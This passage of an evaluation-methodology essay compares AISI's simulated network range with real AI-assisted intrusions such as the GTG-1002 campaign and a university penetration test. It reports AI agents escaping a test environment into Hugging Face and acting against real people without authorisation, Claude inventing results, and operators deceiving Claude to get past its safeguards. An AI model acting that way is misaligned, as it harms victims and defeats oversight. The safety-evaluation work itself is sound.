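Investigators have seen intruders use earlier AI systems, so some questions about computer intrusion are now partly attributive. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in the second quarter of 2026. An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and, in less than six hours, used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials.

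It is hard to tell how much of this theft was due to the AI system, because nobody saw the same attacker work without it. The attacker might have managed the theft anyway with ordinary tools, perhaps over several days. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) tries to estimate uplift in cases like this from how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation. These estimates still depend on a judgement about what the attacker would have done without AI.

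Such cases can support the claim that existing systems have helped some attackers at some stages, but they are much weaker evidence about the next system. The cases Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its Fable and Mythos-class models appeared in only one, a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a system's outputs. We therefore still have to predict how much those models would help an intruder.

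Attribution could also become harder as more attackers use AI. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, as assuming that every threat actor now uses AI in some capacity. If he is right, X is the same for everyone again, as it would be in a region where every household had a net. Evaluators could compare today's attackers with those of a few years ago, but software and defences have changed since then. Comparing attackers who use AI at different stages would avoid that problem, although more skilled attackers may also use it differently.

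Biology offers much less evidence of real misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* covers five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. Anthropic said it could not assert that the scientists intended harm, and that the cases did not concretely show that anyone would ever use the capability to make a weapon. In one case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on avian influenza, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*.

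An attributive question about these cases is whether Claude improved the scientists' plans. The answer would concern trained people at the planning stage, and the company's records of their conversations would not show what happened in a laboratory. Whether an AI system would help someone carry out a biological attack is still an entirely predictive question, because none of these cases includes an attack. Historical weapons programmes can provide evidence about some later stages, but they predate these AI systems.

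### Five sources of evidence

Different sources can give an evaluator different evidence. The table shows what each can reveal about the earlier example of an intruder who steals customer records.

| Source | What the evaluator could learn | What could make the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-intelligence records | Which steps real intruders give to AI systems | Investigators know only about the intruders they detect |
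| Recorded attempts and attack histories, as in Google DeepMind's framework | Which stages take attackers the most time and money | Intruders may be able to skip an expensive stage |
| An experiment on one component | Whether the database software raises an alarm when someone copies every record | Staff may ignore the alarm |
| An authorised test on the live network | Whether the staff on duty stop an intruder | The staff may know that a test is coming |
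| Structured expert interviews | How staff would probably respond to an alarm at night | The experts may never have dealt with an intruder using such a system |

### Threat-intelligence records

Technology companies compile threat-intelligence records from several sources. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations, activity on Google's AI system Gemini, and the group's other research. Anthropic warns that the cases it publishes aren't typical misuse, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. An evaluator can use such a collection to show that a type of misuse has happened, but not to estimate how often.

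Detection also skews the sample toward intrusions that are easier to notice. If 60 out of 100 intrusions are noisy and 40 are quiet, and investigators detect 80% of the noisy ones and 20% of the quiet ones, they will have records of 48 noisy intrusions and 8 quiet ones. Noisy intrusions then make up 86% of the records but 60% of all intrusions. These records are especially misleading about the stage at which an intruder has to stay unnoticed, because every intruder in them was noticed at some point.

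This may already affect what is known about AI-assisted attacks. Current automated attack tools favour speed over stealth and leave recognisable traces, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, a Spanish-language account of Google's November 2026 threat report. That could be true of the tools in general, or it could partly reflect which tools investigators can find.

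An AI company can also miss much of what an attacker does. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes automated systems that register new accounts for attackers, and services that give them anonymous access to AI models. Help Net Security reports that a China-linked espionage group could switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, so each company could see only the work done with its own product. Attackers who run a model on their own computers leave no record with any AI company.

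Investigators sometimes have to infer that an attacker used AI. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit (one that uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed criminals had developed with AI. It did not think they had used Gemini, so it had no conversation logs. It inferred AI use from features of the code, including unusually many explanatory comments, a textbook style and an invented severity score.

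This is process tracing applied to an attacker's work. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. On the second point, Google also argues that language models are good at spotting this kind of logical error. The exploit required valid login details, so the case provides no evidence about whether AI helped anyone obtain them. Google may have prevented the planned attack, in which case there is no outcome to explain.

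Records of real-world misuse go out of date quickly. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* announced that attackers had begun using new AI-enabled malware in active operations. In early September 2026, Help Net Security reported that Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that on 16 November 2026, Google described a system called exploit_agent and said this was the first time it had identified attackers who had fully automated both the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

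The November finding is consistent with the September one. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguished the activity it had observed from attacks autonomous at every stage. But an evaluator who relied on the September statement to rule out automation at those two stages would have had to revise the comparison ten weeks later.

### Using records to choose what to test

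*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses records of misuse to decide which stages to test. Researchers analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, involving actors in over 20 countries. They combined these with data on past incidents to choose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. The recorded attempts show what attackers wanted from AI, but not whether the answers helped them.

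The researchers then looked for bottlenecks in Mandiant's reconstructions of past attacks and checked their conclusions with a survey of ten offensive-security experts, all from Google. The survey covered 13 attacks since 2010 that had, or could have had, exceptionally serious effects. Each expert estimated how many days of work and how much money it would take to repeat each phase of two attacks. They gave ranges, rated their confidence and assumed that the attacker was a median-skilled security expert at Google working without AI.

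For seven of the attacks, two experts estimated the costs, saw each other's reasoning and could revise their own figures. For each of the other six, one expert estimated the costs and a second gave anonymous feedback. The researchers converted the days into dollars at $500,000 a year. They counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

Weaponization, in which the attacker prepares the tools for the attack, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. Installation took only 3%, but a stage that takes few resources can still matter to an inability claim if the attack can't succeed without it.

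With 13 cases, a single attack can change the results a great deal. The average cost of the final phase, actions on objectives, was $525,000, but it fell to $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds attack. Most of the cases were successful attacks, and a stage where most attackers fail may look cheap if the sample includes only those who got through it. Estimates for a security expert at Google may also be a poor guide to the costs a novice would face.

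The researchers used their results to select 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges, and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that evaluators had concentrated on exploitation and neglected evasion and other stages where AI showed significant potential.

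Evaluators can take the warning about neglected stages seriously without relying on these scores, which come from an old model. But in the framework, evidence about real attacks mainly helps evaluators decide what to test. After using it to choose evasion, they still have to find out whether evading detection in a challenge is like evading it in a company.

### Experiments, live tests and interviews

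An experiment on one component, such as testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes, can provide evidence about the target without running the whole pathway there. Similarly, an evaluator could send harmless test messages through a real company's email filter. This would show how the filter treats those messages, but not whether employees would open the ones that got through.

Roque (2018), in *Prediction in Cyber Security*, distinguishes between engineered and natural mechanisms, which helps with choosing an experiment. Engineered mechanisms include the rules by which software grants a user more privileges. Testers can learn about them by running the specific software in its specific environment. Natural mechanisms include people's tendency to click on links in emails. To study these, researchers need a sample of people, and the results may not apply to another organisation or may change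 because participants know they are in a study.

In an authorised test on a live system, an organisation permits a tester to attack its real network within agreed limits. The test can cover several components together, along with the people who run them, and is the closest an evaluator can come to observing the stage in the target. But organisations that agree to such tests may have better defences than those that don't, and the limits may exclude methods that criminals would use. Even 50 attempts on one organisation's network give a sample of only one organisation.

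Khaama Press reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's experimental agents escaped their testing environment in July 2026 and got into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI development platform, without authorisation. This accident shows that AI agents could get through some stages of the pathway against a real company. It doesn't measure uplift, which is how much the agents improve a human attacker's chances, because no human attacker was involved.

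Defenders can also learn about attackers by provoking a response. Roque describes how American naval intelligence did this before the Battle of Midway in 1942. Analysts suspected that "AF" in intercepted Japanese messages meant Midway, so they had the base send an unencrypted message reporting a problem with its water supply. A few days later, they decrypted a Japanese message that said AF had a water problem. A decoy computer, known as a honeypot, works similarly. It can record failed attempts at a stage, which seldom appear in incident reports. But some intruders may recognise the decoy and behave differently.

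Interviews are useful when a stage depends on how people would respond to something new. They avoid the extrapolator's circle because the interviewee only has to imagine the new system being introduced. A security manager may know that nobody reads alerts at weekends without being able to say how many more break-ins an AI system would cause. Khosrowi thinks such answers can help establish whether a mechanism is similar, but he doesn't expect them to reveal the exact size of an effect. Evaluators could use them to support the assumptions behind reweighting and take the numbers from other sources.

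Google DeepMind's survey has some features worth copying, particularly the separate estimates for each phase, the ranges, and the chance to respond to another expert's reasoning. An evaluator studying ordinary companies should also include people from several of them, because ten experts from one employer are likely to share some assumptions.

### Starting from the target

So far, the evaluator has begun with a test and looked for evidence that its result carries over. In *Against external validity*, Reiss (2018) argues that researchers should instead begin with a hypothesis about the target and ask what evidence would establish it. That evidence may turn out to include an experiment on a model, but researchers shouldn't assume they need one.

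One of his arguments uses three probabilities. Let q be the chance that a study is right about the model, r the chance that what is true of the model is also true of the target, and p the chance that the best direct study of the target is right. Extrapolating is then worthwhile only if:

r × q > p

If r is 0.85 and p is 0.7, then q has to be above about 0.82. An extrapolation can go wrong in two places, so each step has to be quite reliable to beat a mediocre direct study. Reiss doesn't believe that methods have fixed reliabilities like these. He grants the assumption to people who treat randomised experiments as the gold standard, to show that extrapolation is demanding even on their terms.

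The inequality supports different choices at different stages. No direct study exists of a takeover that depends on an unreleased AI system, so even a weak test may be the best evidence available. Investigators do have direct records of how long companies take to notice an intruder, and a simulated network with volunteer guards would probably be worse evidence. Evaluators can also combine tests with direct evidence, which the inequality doesn't cover.

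In Reiss's account, evidence supports a hypothesis directly if researchers would expect to see it were the hypothesis true, and indirectly if it is incompatible with a rival explanation. He illustrates indirect support with research on lung cancer. Some people attributed the rise in deaths to errors in diagnosis, but a 1955 study showed that the errors would then have to be about ten times as great among men as among women, which was extremely unlikely. A hypothesis is better justified the more of its serious rivals researchers have ruled out.

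Figures in NTN24's report can be used to try this. Vulnerability disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day exploits rose only from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, before jumping to 22 in August. One hypothesis is that attackers' use of AI caused much of the increase. Google says that language models are particularly effective with flaws that already have a patch, because attackers have less material to search. If the hypothesis is right, exploits of patched flaws should have risen faster than zero-day exploits, and until August the figures are broadly consistent with that.

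But there are rival explanations. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, which would increase disclosures even if attackers' behaviour hadn't changed, and companies may have become better at detecting exploits. To rule these out, an investigator would need separate figures for attacks and disclosures, and some measure of how hard people were looking. The August jump in zero-days also needs explaining. The hypothesis has some direct support here, but it isn't yet well justified.

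Reiss still sees several uses for models, including helping researchers form a hypothesis or make one more specific. Rats and mice exposed to vinyl chloride developed angiosarcoma of the liver, and doctors later found the same cancer in exposed people. This cancer is so rare that other causes could hardly explain the connection. AI tests could help in the same way if evaluators recorded the distinctive mistakes that a system makes at each stage. Investigators could then look for the same mistakes in real intrusions, as Google did with the invented severity score.

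A model can also provide support through what Reiss calls a bridge principle. For example, IARC says that every known human carcinogen that has been adequately studied in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. If a chemical causes cancer in people, researchers can therefore expect a positive animal result. A comparable principle for AI would be that every system that has helped real intruders at some stage had also passed a certain test of that stage. Nobody has established such a principle, but threat reports could refute one. If a report showed that a system that failed the test had carried out that stage of a real intrusion, evaluators could no longer treat passing the test as necessary for providing that help.

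Reiss's objection to extrapolation is weaker when good direct evidence is unavailable. In IARC's assessment of benzo[a]pyrene, animal experiments and a shared mechanism made up for missing human studies, so the animal evidence helped support the conclusion as well as suggest a hypothesis. Reiss accepts that animal evidence can sometimes help justify a conclusion about people, but he thinks this requires stronger bridge principles than researchers usually have.

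Reiss's approach would mainly change the order of work. An evaluator would list the evidence each stage needs before building a test, and might find that some stages need no test. This would make it harder to choose stages just because challenges for them are available. New systems would still need testing, and an evaluator who starts with a precise claim and checks stages separately already does much of what Reiss recommends.

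### When no evidence is available

Roque distinguishes what is currently unknown from what is unknowable in practice. The number of companies with security staff on duty at night is unknown until someone surveys them. An evaluator probably can't find out how a particular criminal group will respond to next year's defences, partly because the group may change its methods once it learns what the defenders know. When something is only currently unknown, the evaluator should name the missing study and say what result would change the conclusion.

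In the second case, the evaluator can work out whether the missing answer matters. Suppose an attacker with the AI system has a 30% chance of taking over a computer, and the chance of then stealing the records is unknown. The overall chance of success is between 0% and 30%. If the company would add safeguards only above 40%, it doesn't need to know more about the theft. If its threshold is 10%, the decision depends on whether the chance of theft after a takeover is greater than one in three. Rough judgements from several experts might settle that, even though none could give an exact figure.

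If the evaluator has no basis for even a rough judgement, they should use the value least favourable to the claim. For an inability claim, that means assuming the attacker gets through the unknown stage and checking whether another stage would still stop them. For a claim that a system can complete an attack, it means treating the claim as unproven or narrowing it.

A company can sometimes obtain the missing evidence by releasing a system to a limited group and monitoring how people use it, which gradually turns a predictive question into an attributive one. This may be reasonable for types of intrusion where early misuse would be limited and investigators would probably notice it. It is a bad way to learn about biological attacks, since the first clear evidence might be an outbreak, so the company has to decide on safeguards against them while it is still uncertain about the stage.

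## Worked comparison: a simulated network attack and real intrusions

The UK's AISI tests AI systems on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". This test is a good one to compare with real intrusions because evaluators have published results for several AI systems, and there is now some evidence about how AI agents perform on real networks.

The procedure begins with a claim, and an evaluator might use this test to support either of two claims. The ability claim is that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could break into a company's network from outside and steal its data, if someone directed it to and no safeguard stopped it. The inability claim is that GLM-5.2 could not do this or help a person do it. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it, and its developer can't withdraw it after release. A mistaken inability claim would therefore be hard to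 put right.

### The range and its results

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network for attack exercises. In a joint assessment from July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) describe it as having about 20 machines in four sections and a 32-step attack path. They estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the path. The AI system starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

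According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, and the objective is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A system that reaches step 16 has therefore probably done less than half the work.

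Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. The table combines figures from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April), AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May) and the joint assessment (July).

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Completed the range | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 steps |
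| April | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 22 steps |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| July | GLM-5.2 | No completion reported | 11 steps |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 steps |
| July | Leading US models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two | 28.5 steps |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Three completions out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six out of ten with 26% to 88%. These results alone can't establish that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better than the earlier one. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Evaluators should record which version they tested, because the name "Mythos Preview" covers both.

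The evaluator also needs to know how the systems passed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that staff read the transcripts behind all the institute's published capability results, and that the institute knows of no successful cheating in them. The completions therefore seem genuine, although a reviewer can miss a shortcut.

### The stages side by side

AISI says its ranges are easier than real networks because they have no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI / CAISI add that The Last Ones contains an "intentional attack path", so its builders made sure that a route to the data exists.

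In the comparison below, the top row is for differences that affect the whole attack.

| Stage | In the range | In a real intrusion | Shared or in doubt | Ground | Effect on the test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attack | Safeguards off or easy to avoid; limited budget; no human help | Attackers may face safeguards, but can spend more and step in when the system gets stuck | In doubt | Known differences | Could push it either way |
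| Reconnaissance | About 20 machines and a guaranteed route | Sometimes thousands of machines, perhaps with no usable route | In doubt | Known difference in size and difficulty | Makes success easier |
| Entry | The evaluator supplies access | The attacker must break in or obtain access some other way | In doubt | The range doesn't test it | Makes success easier |
| Movement through the network | Machines with deliberate weaknesses | A mixture of weak and well-maintained machines | Shared where the software and weaknesses match; otherwise in doubt | The same software with the same settings | Makes success easier if real machines are better maintained |
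| Staying undetected | Nobody watching and no cost for raising an alarm | Software and staff that may notice an intruder and cut them off | In doubt | The range lacks this causal link | Makes success easier |
| Final objective | Copy data from a specified database | Decide what is valuable, check that it is real and copy it | Copying is shared where the software matches; choosing and checking are in doubt | The same software; the range fixes the target | Makes success somewhat easier |

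Most of these doubts would disappear if the claim covered only small, poorly secured networks that the attacker already had access to. AISI makes roughly this claim about Mythos Preview, and says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The broader claim about ability in this example needs evidence from real networks.

### A real campaign and a live test

The best-documented real case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

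It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People were mainly involved when the attack moved from one stage to the next:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several organisations' systems at the same time, with very little guidance | Chose the organisations |
| Entry | Found weaknesses, tested them and gained access | Approved the attack |
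| Movement through the network | Collected login details and worked out what they gave access to | Reviewed them and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Final objective | Searched databases and sorted the data by its value to the group | Approved what to take |

In one example of a break-in, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the human operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and the operator worked for 5 to 20 minutes.

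Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it claimed to have login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The group therefore had to check Claude's results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The report warrants caution, partly because Anthropic is describing misuse of its own product. Outsiders can check little of the account, since Anthropic did not publish the victims' names, the exact number of successful intrusions, or technical traces that other investigators could look for on their own networks. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude, so its estimate of the operators' share of the work would leave out anything they did with other tools.

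Anthropic inferred Claude's autonomy partly from the number and speed of its requests, which reached several operations per second. That pace is strong evidence that nobody was typing each command, but weaker evidence about who was making the important decisions. The report therefore gives stronger support for the claim that Claude carried out most of the steps in some successful intrusions than for the figure of 80 to 90%.

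We also can't calculate a reliable success rate from it. If a "handful" means four or five, the group got into 13 to 17% of its targets. But Anthropic was banning the group's accounts as it discovered them, so the group might have succeeded more often if left alone, and a less capable group might have done worse.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a live network. A large research university allowed ten security professionals and several AI agents to look for weaknesses in its computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, uses a supervising AI model to assign tasks to other agents working in parallel.

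Each weakness's score depended on how difficult it was to find and exploit and how serious it was. The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 reports were valid. It would have come third on the number of valid reports alone, behind two people with 13 each.

The second version of ARTEMIS, which used only GPT-5, beat half of the ten professionals, but 55% of its reports were valid, while eight of the professionals made no invalid reports. In one kind of mistake, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a system when the system had sent it back to the login page.

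This is unusually direct evidence about real machines, but the task was to find weaknesses, not to carry out a complete attack. The sample was also too small for useful statistical tests and covered only one organisation.

### Reconnaissance and entry

The weaknesses ARTEMIS missed help explain why the guaranteed route in The Last Ones matters. Lin and colleagues chose four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had not, and reran the GPT-5 version with different amounts of guidance. It found all four at least once, though not at every level of guidance. They concluded that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting it.

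The professionals also missed a lot. Most of the 49 weaknesses they found were each found by only one or two people. An attacker on a network like this has to decide where to look, and most places lead nowhere useful. A range of 20 machines with a deliberate route through it has fewer wrong places to look, so a high score there may overstate how well a system would explore a large network.

On the other hand, an attacker doesn't need to find every weakness. GTG-1002 tried about 30 organisations, and Claude mapped several of them in parallel. If Claude couldn't find a route into one, the group could move on to another. The difference at this stage therefore matters for a claim that a system could attack a particular company, but less for a claim that it could find a victim somewhere.

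The range provides no evidence about entry, because the evaluators give the system access. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes a test that includes this stage. The test contains 110 weaknesses in 15 real web applications, and it also has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. It covers the stages from exploring a network from the outside to taking over machines within it. The paper reports that current systems can complete a meaningful share of the tasks but are "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

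GTG-1002's successes show that an AI system can get through this stage against some real organisations when people choose the targets and approve the attacks. ARTEMIS is weaker evidence about entry, because each participant in the university test received an account with a student's permissions. Seven of the network's 12 sections were open to the public, but the agents didn't start as complete outsiders.

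In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, OpenAI's agents also gained access to a real company's systems without anyone giving them that access. But no human attacker directed them, so the incident provides little evidence about how well an AI system would follow a criminal's plan.

Attackers can also skip the entry stage. Anthropic's report mentions an earlier campaign in which the attacker began with remote-access connections that were already compromised. The starting point of The Last Ones is realistic for such an attacker. It remains unclear whether an AI system could break in for an attacker who starts with no access, but its failure to do so wouldn't protect a company whose login details criminals already had.

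### From the first machine to the data

The Last Ones is most informative about movement through the network. An attack that works in the range should also work against a company running the same vulnerable software with the same settings, at least until someone intervenes. In GTG-1002's campaign, Claude used stolen login details to move between real systems, which is direct evidence that an AI system can do this outside a simulation.

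When the best professionals in the university test found a way into a machine, they were more likely than ARTEMIS to use it to get further into the network. ARTEMIS tended to report what it had found and move on, and once missed a more serious vulnerability as a result. This may be a weakness, but the participants' job was to report vulnerabilities, so an agent told to reach a database might not behave this way.

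Real machines can also differ in ways that help or hinder AI agents but don't appear in a short list of weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness that required using a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS, which worked through text commands, found it only with extra guidance. The professionals gave up on an older server because modern browsers wouldn't open its page, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

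A range with only one of these two kinds of machine would give a misleading comparison of agents and people. Lin and colleagues used models from 2025, so agents that are better at using graphical interfaces may have overcome the first problem by now.

The sources describe the range's final objective slightly differently. AISI calls it "full network takeover", while *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* gives the goal as stealing data from a protected database. An intruder can steal one database without controlling the whole network, so a system may be able to steal data without completing all 32 steps. A system that stops at step 25 has failed the range, but it may already have reached data that would be valuable to a real company.

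The range also specifies what to take, whereas a real intruder has to work out what is valuable. Claude did much of this work for GTG-1002, sorting stolen data by its usefulness as intelligence. However, its habit of inventing results is a bigger problem for a real attacker. A false claim to have found the data simply earns no credit in the range, but a real operator might act on it or spend hours checking it.

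These observations partly resolve the doubt by showing that an AI system can move through a real network and collect valuable data if someone checks its work and nobody stops it.

### Staying undetected

Setting off alarms does not lower a system's score in The Last Ones. An evaluator could count the actions in the logs that ordinary security software would have flagged. This would give a rough idea of how detectable the system was, but not of how well it could avoid detection if it tried, because the test gave it no reason to be careful.

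The evidence from real networks is also thin. The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this made the defensive conditions unrealistic. The result shows that the network's defences flagged some activity, but not how far ARTEMIS or the professionals would have got if the staff had responded as usual.

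Anthropic divides GTG-1002's campaign into six phases, none of which is about hiding from the victims' security staff. It doesn't report how many of the roughly 30 targeted organisations noticed the attack themselves or stopped it. A few failed to prevent intrusions even though Claude sometimes worked at a conspicuous speed, but we don't know how well they were defended.

People have stopped AI agents in at least one other real case. AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organisations without authorisation in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber challenge. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer spotted it and refused. AISI says that none of the attempts succeeded. The agents weren't carrying out a planned intrusion into a company, so this is only weak evidence that an attentive person can interrupt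 one.

Some researchers have added defenders to simulated networks. In one scenario in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker faced a technology company's network of about 20 machines. In the better of two sessions, it took a little over four hours to gain full control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered. The paper also tested AI models as defenders, and in two of the defended set-ups they stopped the attacker from capturing any flags. Defenders can therefore prevent an attacker from scoring on a network that would otherwise be an easy target.

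That result can't be applied directly to real companies, because even a range with active defenders could be easier or harder to attack than a particular company's network. An AI defender in a small simulation may respond within seconds, while an employee might not read an alert until after the weekend. Commercial security products may also behave differently from the defences in a range. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) explains that leading products now include AI components that make their own decisions, and that these decisions vary between vendors.

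Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that evaluations probably need active defenders now that AI systems have outgrown simpler tests. They also warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. AISI said in April and May 2026 that it planned to add active defences to its ranges. None of the titles of posts AISI had published by late October 2026 announces results from such a range.

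This stage is therefore still in doubt. The available evidence suggests that some organisations would fail to stop an AI-assisted intruder and that an active defence can make a very large difference, but it doesn't show how often Mythos Preview would get past an ordinary company's defences.

### What follows for the ability claim

The range provides good evidence of a narrow ability. The newer version of Mythos Preview can often complete a long attack without human help when a person directs it and it has access to a small, vulnerable and undefended network. It succeeded in six of ten attempts, which is enough to show that it can do this but leaves its exact success rate uncertain.

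The original claim was broader, because it included getting in from outside and didn't say that the company had weak defences. The GTG-1002 case gives some support to the part about getting in. Intruders used an earlier Claude model to get into real organisations and steal data, so it would be surprising if Mythos Preview couldn't help similar attackers do the same. This assumes that the newer model is at least as good at every stage and that the attackers can get past its safeguards. The range results support the first assumption for movement through a network, but not for entry or staying undetected.

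Safeguards are a separate obstacle. GTG-1002's operators deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for, but Anthropic eventually detected the campaign and banned their accounts. Lin and colleagues found that some agents refused to take part in the university test, while ARTEMIS, which used the same underlying models, did not refuse. The software around a model can therefore affect whether its safeguards work, but we can't infer from either case how easily someone could misuse Mythos Preview.

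The evidence supports the claim that Mythos Preview could probably help a skilled group complete an intrusion against some poorly defended organisations if its safeguards failed, but not that it could usually break into a well-defended company. An evaluator also can't treat 60% as a real-world success rate, because the range leaves out stages at which real attacks fail, and an attack's overall chance of success is the product of its chances of getting through each stage.

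### What follows for the inability claim

GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average in a test that gave it network access and no opponents. This may look like a strong argument that it couldn't carry out a real intrusion, because a model that can't complete the easy version shouldn't be able to manage the harder one.

This argument would be sound if the range were easier than reality in every relevant way, but real attackers may have advantages over the systems in the test. They can pay for more attempts, use better software around the model, look for easier targets and help the model when it gets stuck.

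Extra attempts cost little. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full run with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so a person with $1,000 could pay for 21. If the model had a 5% chance of completing the range on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, there would be a 60% chance that ten attempts all failed but a 66% chance that at least one of 21 succeeded. An early failure against a real company might alert its defenders, but the attacker could then try another target.

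Better agent software can also make a large difference that simpler tests don't show. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench's capture-the-flag challenges with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with a simpler agent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. But on the university network, the same model scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with the simpler agent. AISI's original evaluation of The Last Ones used a standard agent design, so an attacker with a better one might get further with GLM-5.2 than AISI did.

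AISI says that a system's progress through the range doesn't show whether it stopped because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it lost track of a long plan. A human attacker could compensate for the second problem. GTG-1002's software divided the campaign into smaller tasks, recorded progress and passed information from one session to the next. Claude therefore didn't need to keep track of the whole attack, and similar software might help GLM-5.2.

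The dates provide the strongest evidence against the inability claim. No model completed The Last Ones until April 2026, so whichever version of Claude GTG-1002 used in its September 2025 campaign would almost certainly have failed the range. That version still did most of the work in several successful intrusions, with people directing it. A model therefore doesn't need to be able to complete The Last Ones to give serious help to a real attacker.

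AISI reports that GLM-5.2 got as far through the range as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, after the campaign. On this measure, GLM-5.2 was probably at least as capable as the model GTG-1002 had used. The two models could still differ at stages the range doesn't cover, and a novice might not get the same results as GTG-1002, which was a well-resourced group. But an evaluator can't use GLM-5.2's failure to complete the range as evidence that it would be of little help to a group like GTG-1002.

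### The row that would change the verdict

The row on staying undetected matters most. The range provides no evidence about it, and the evidence from real networks is poor. Better evidence about entry would be useful, but attackers can obtain access in other ways, whereas the risk of detection is harder to avoid unless they choose organisations that don't monitor their networks.

An evaluator could run the same model on the same network with and without defenders. If Mythos Preview still completed about six in ten attempts against realistic defenders, the claim that it can attack well-defended companies would be much more plausible, although it would still need evidence that the model can get into their networks. If it almost never succeeded, the evidence would mainly support the claim that it can attack organisations with weak monitoring.

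If a model repeatedly failed against defenders, that could also provide the first real support for claiming that it can't break into companies that monitor their networks closely. Ten failures wouldn't be enough. Evaluators would need 59 in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate was below 5%, by the same calculation as for past agreements between test and reality. AISI reports that a run with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so 59 runs would cost about $5,000 for the model, and realistic defenders would probably cost far more.

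The evaluators would also have to let the system try to avoid detection, tell it that alarms count against it, and give it the human help a real attacker could provide. Otherwise its failures might show only that it attacked carelessly. Authorised tests at several organisations could then check the result on real networks, as long as the staff on duty responded as they normally would.

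## Worked comparison: a laboratory trial with novices and the biological pathway

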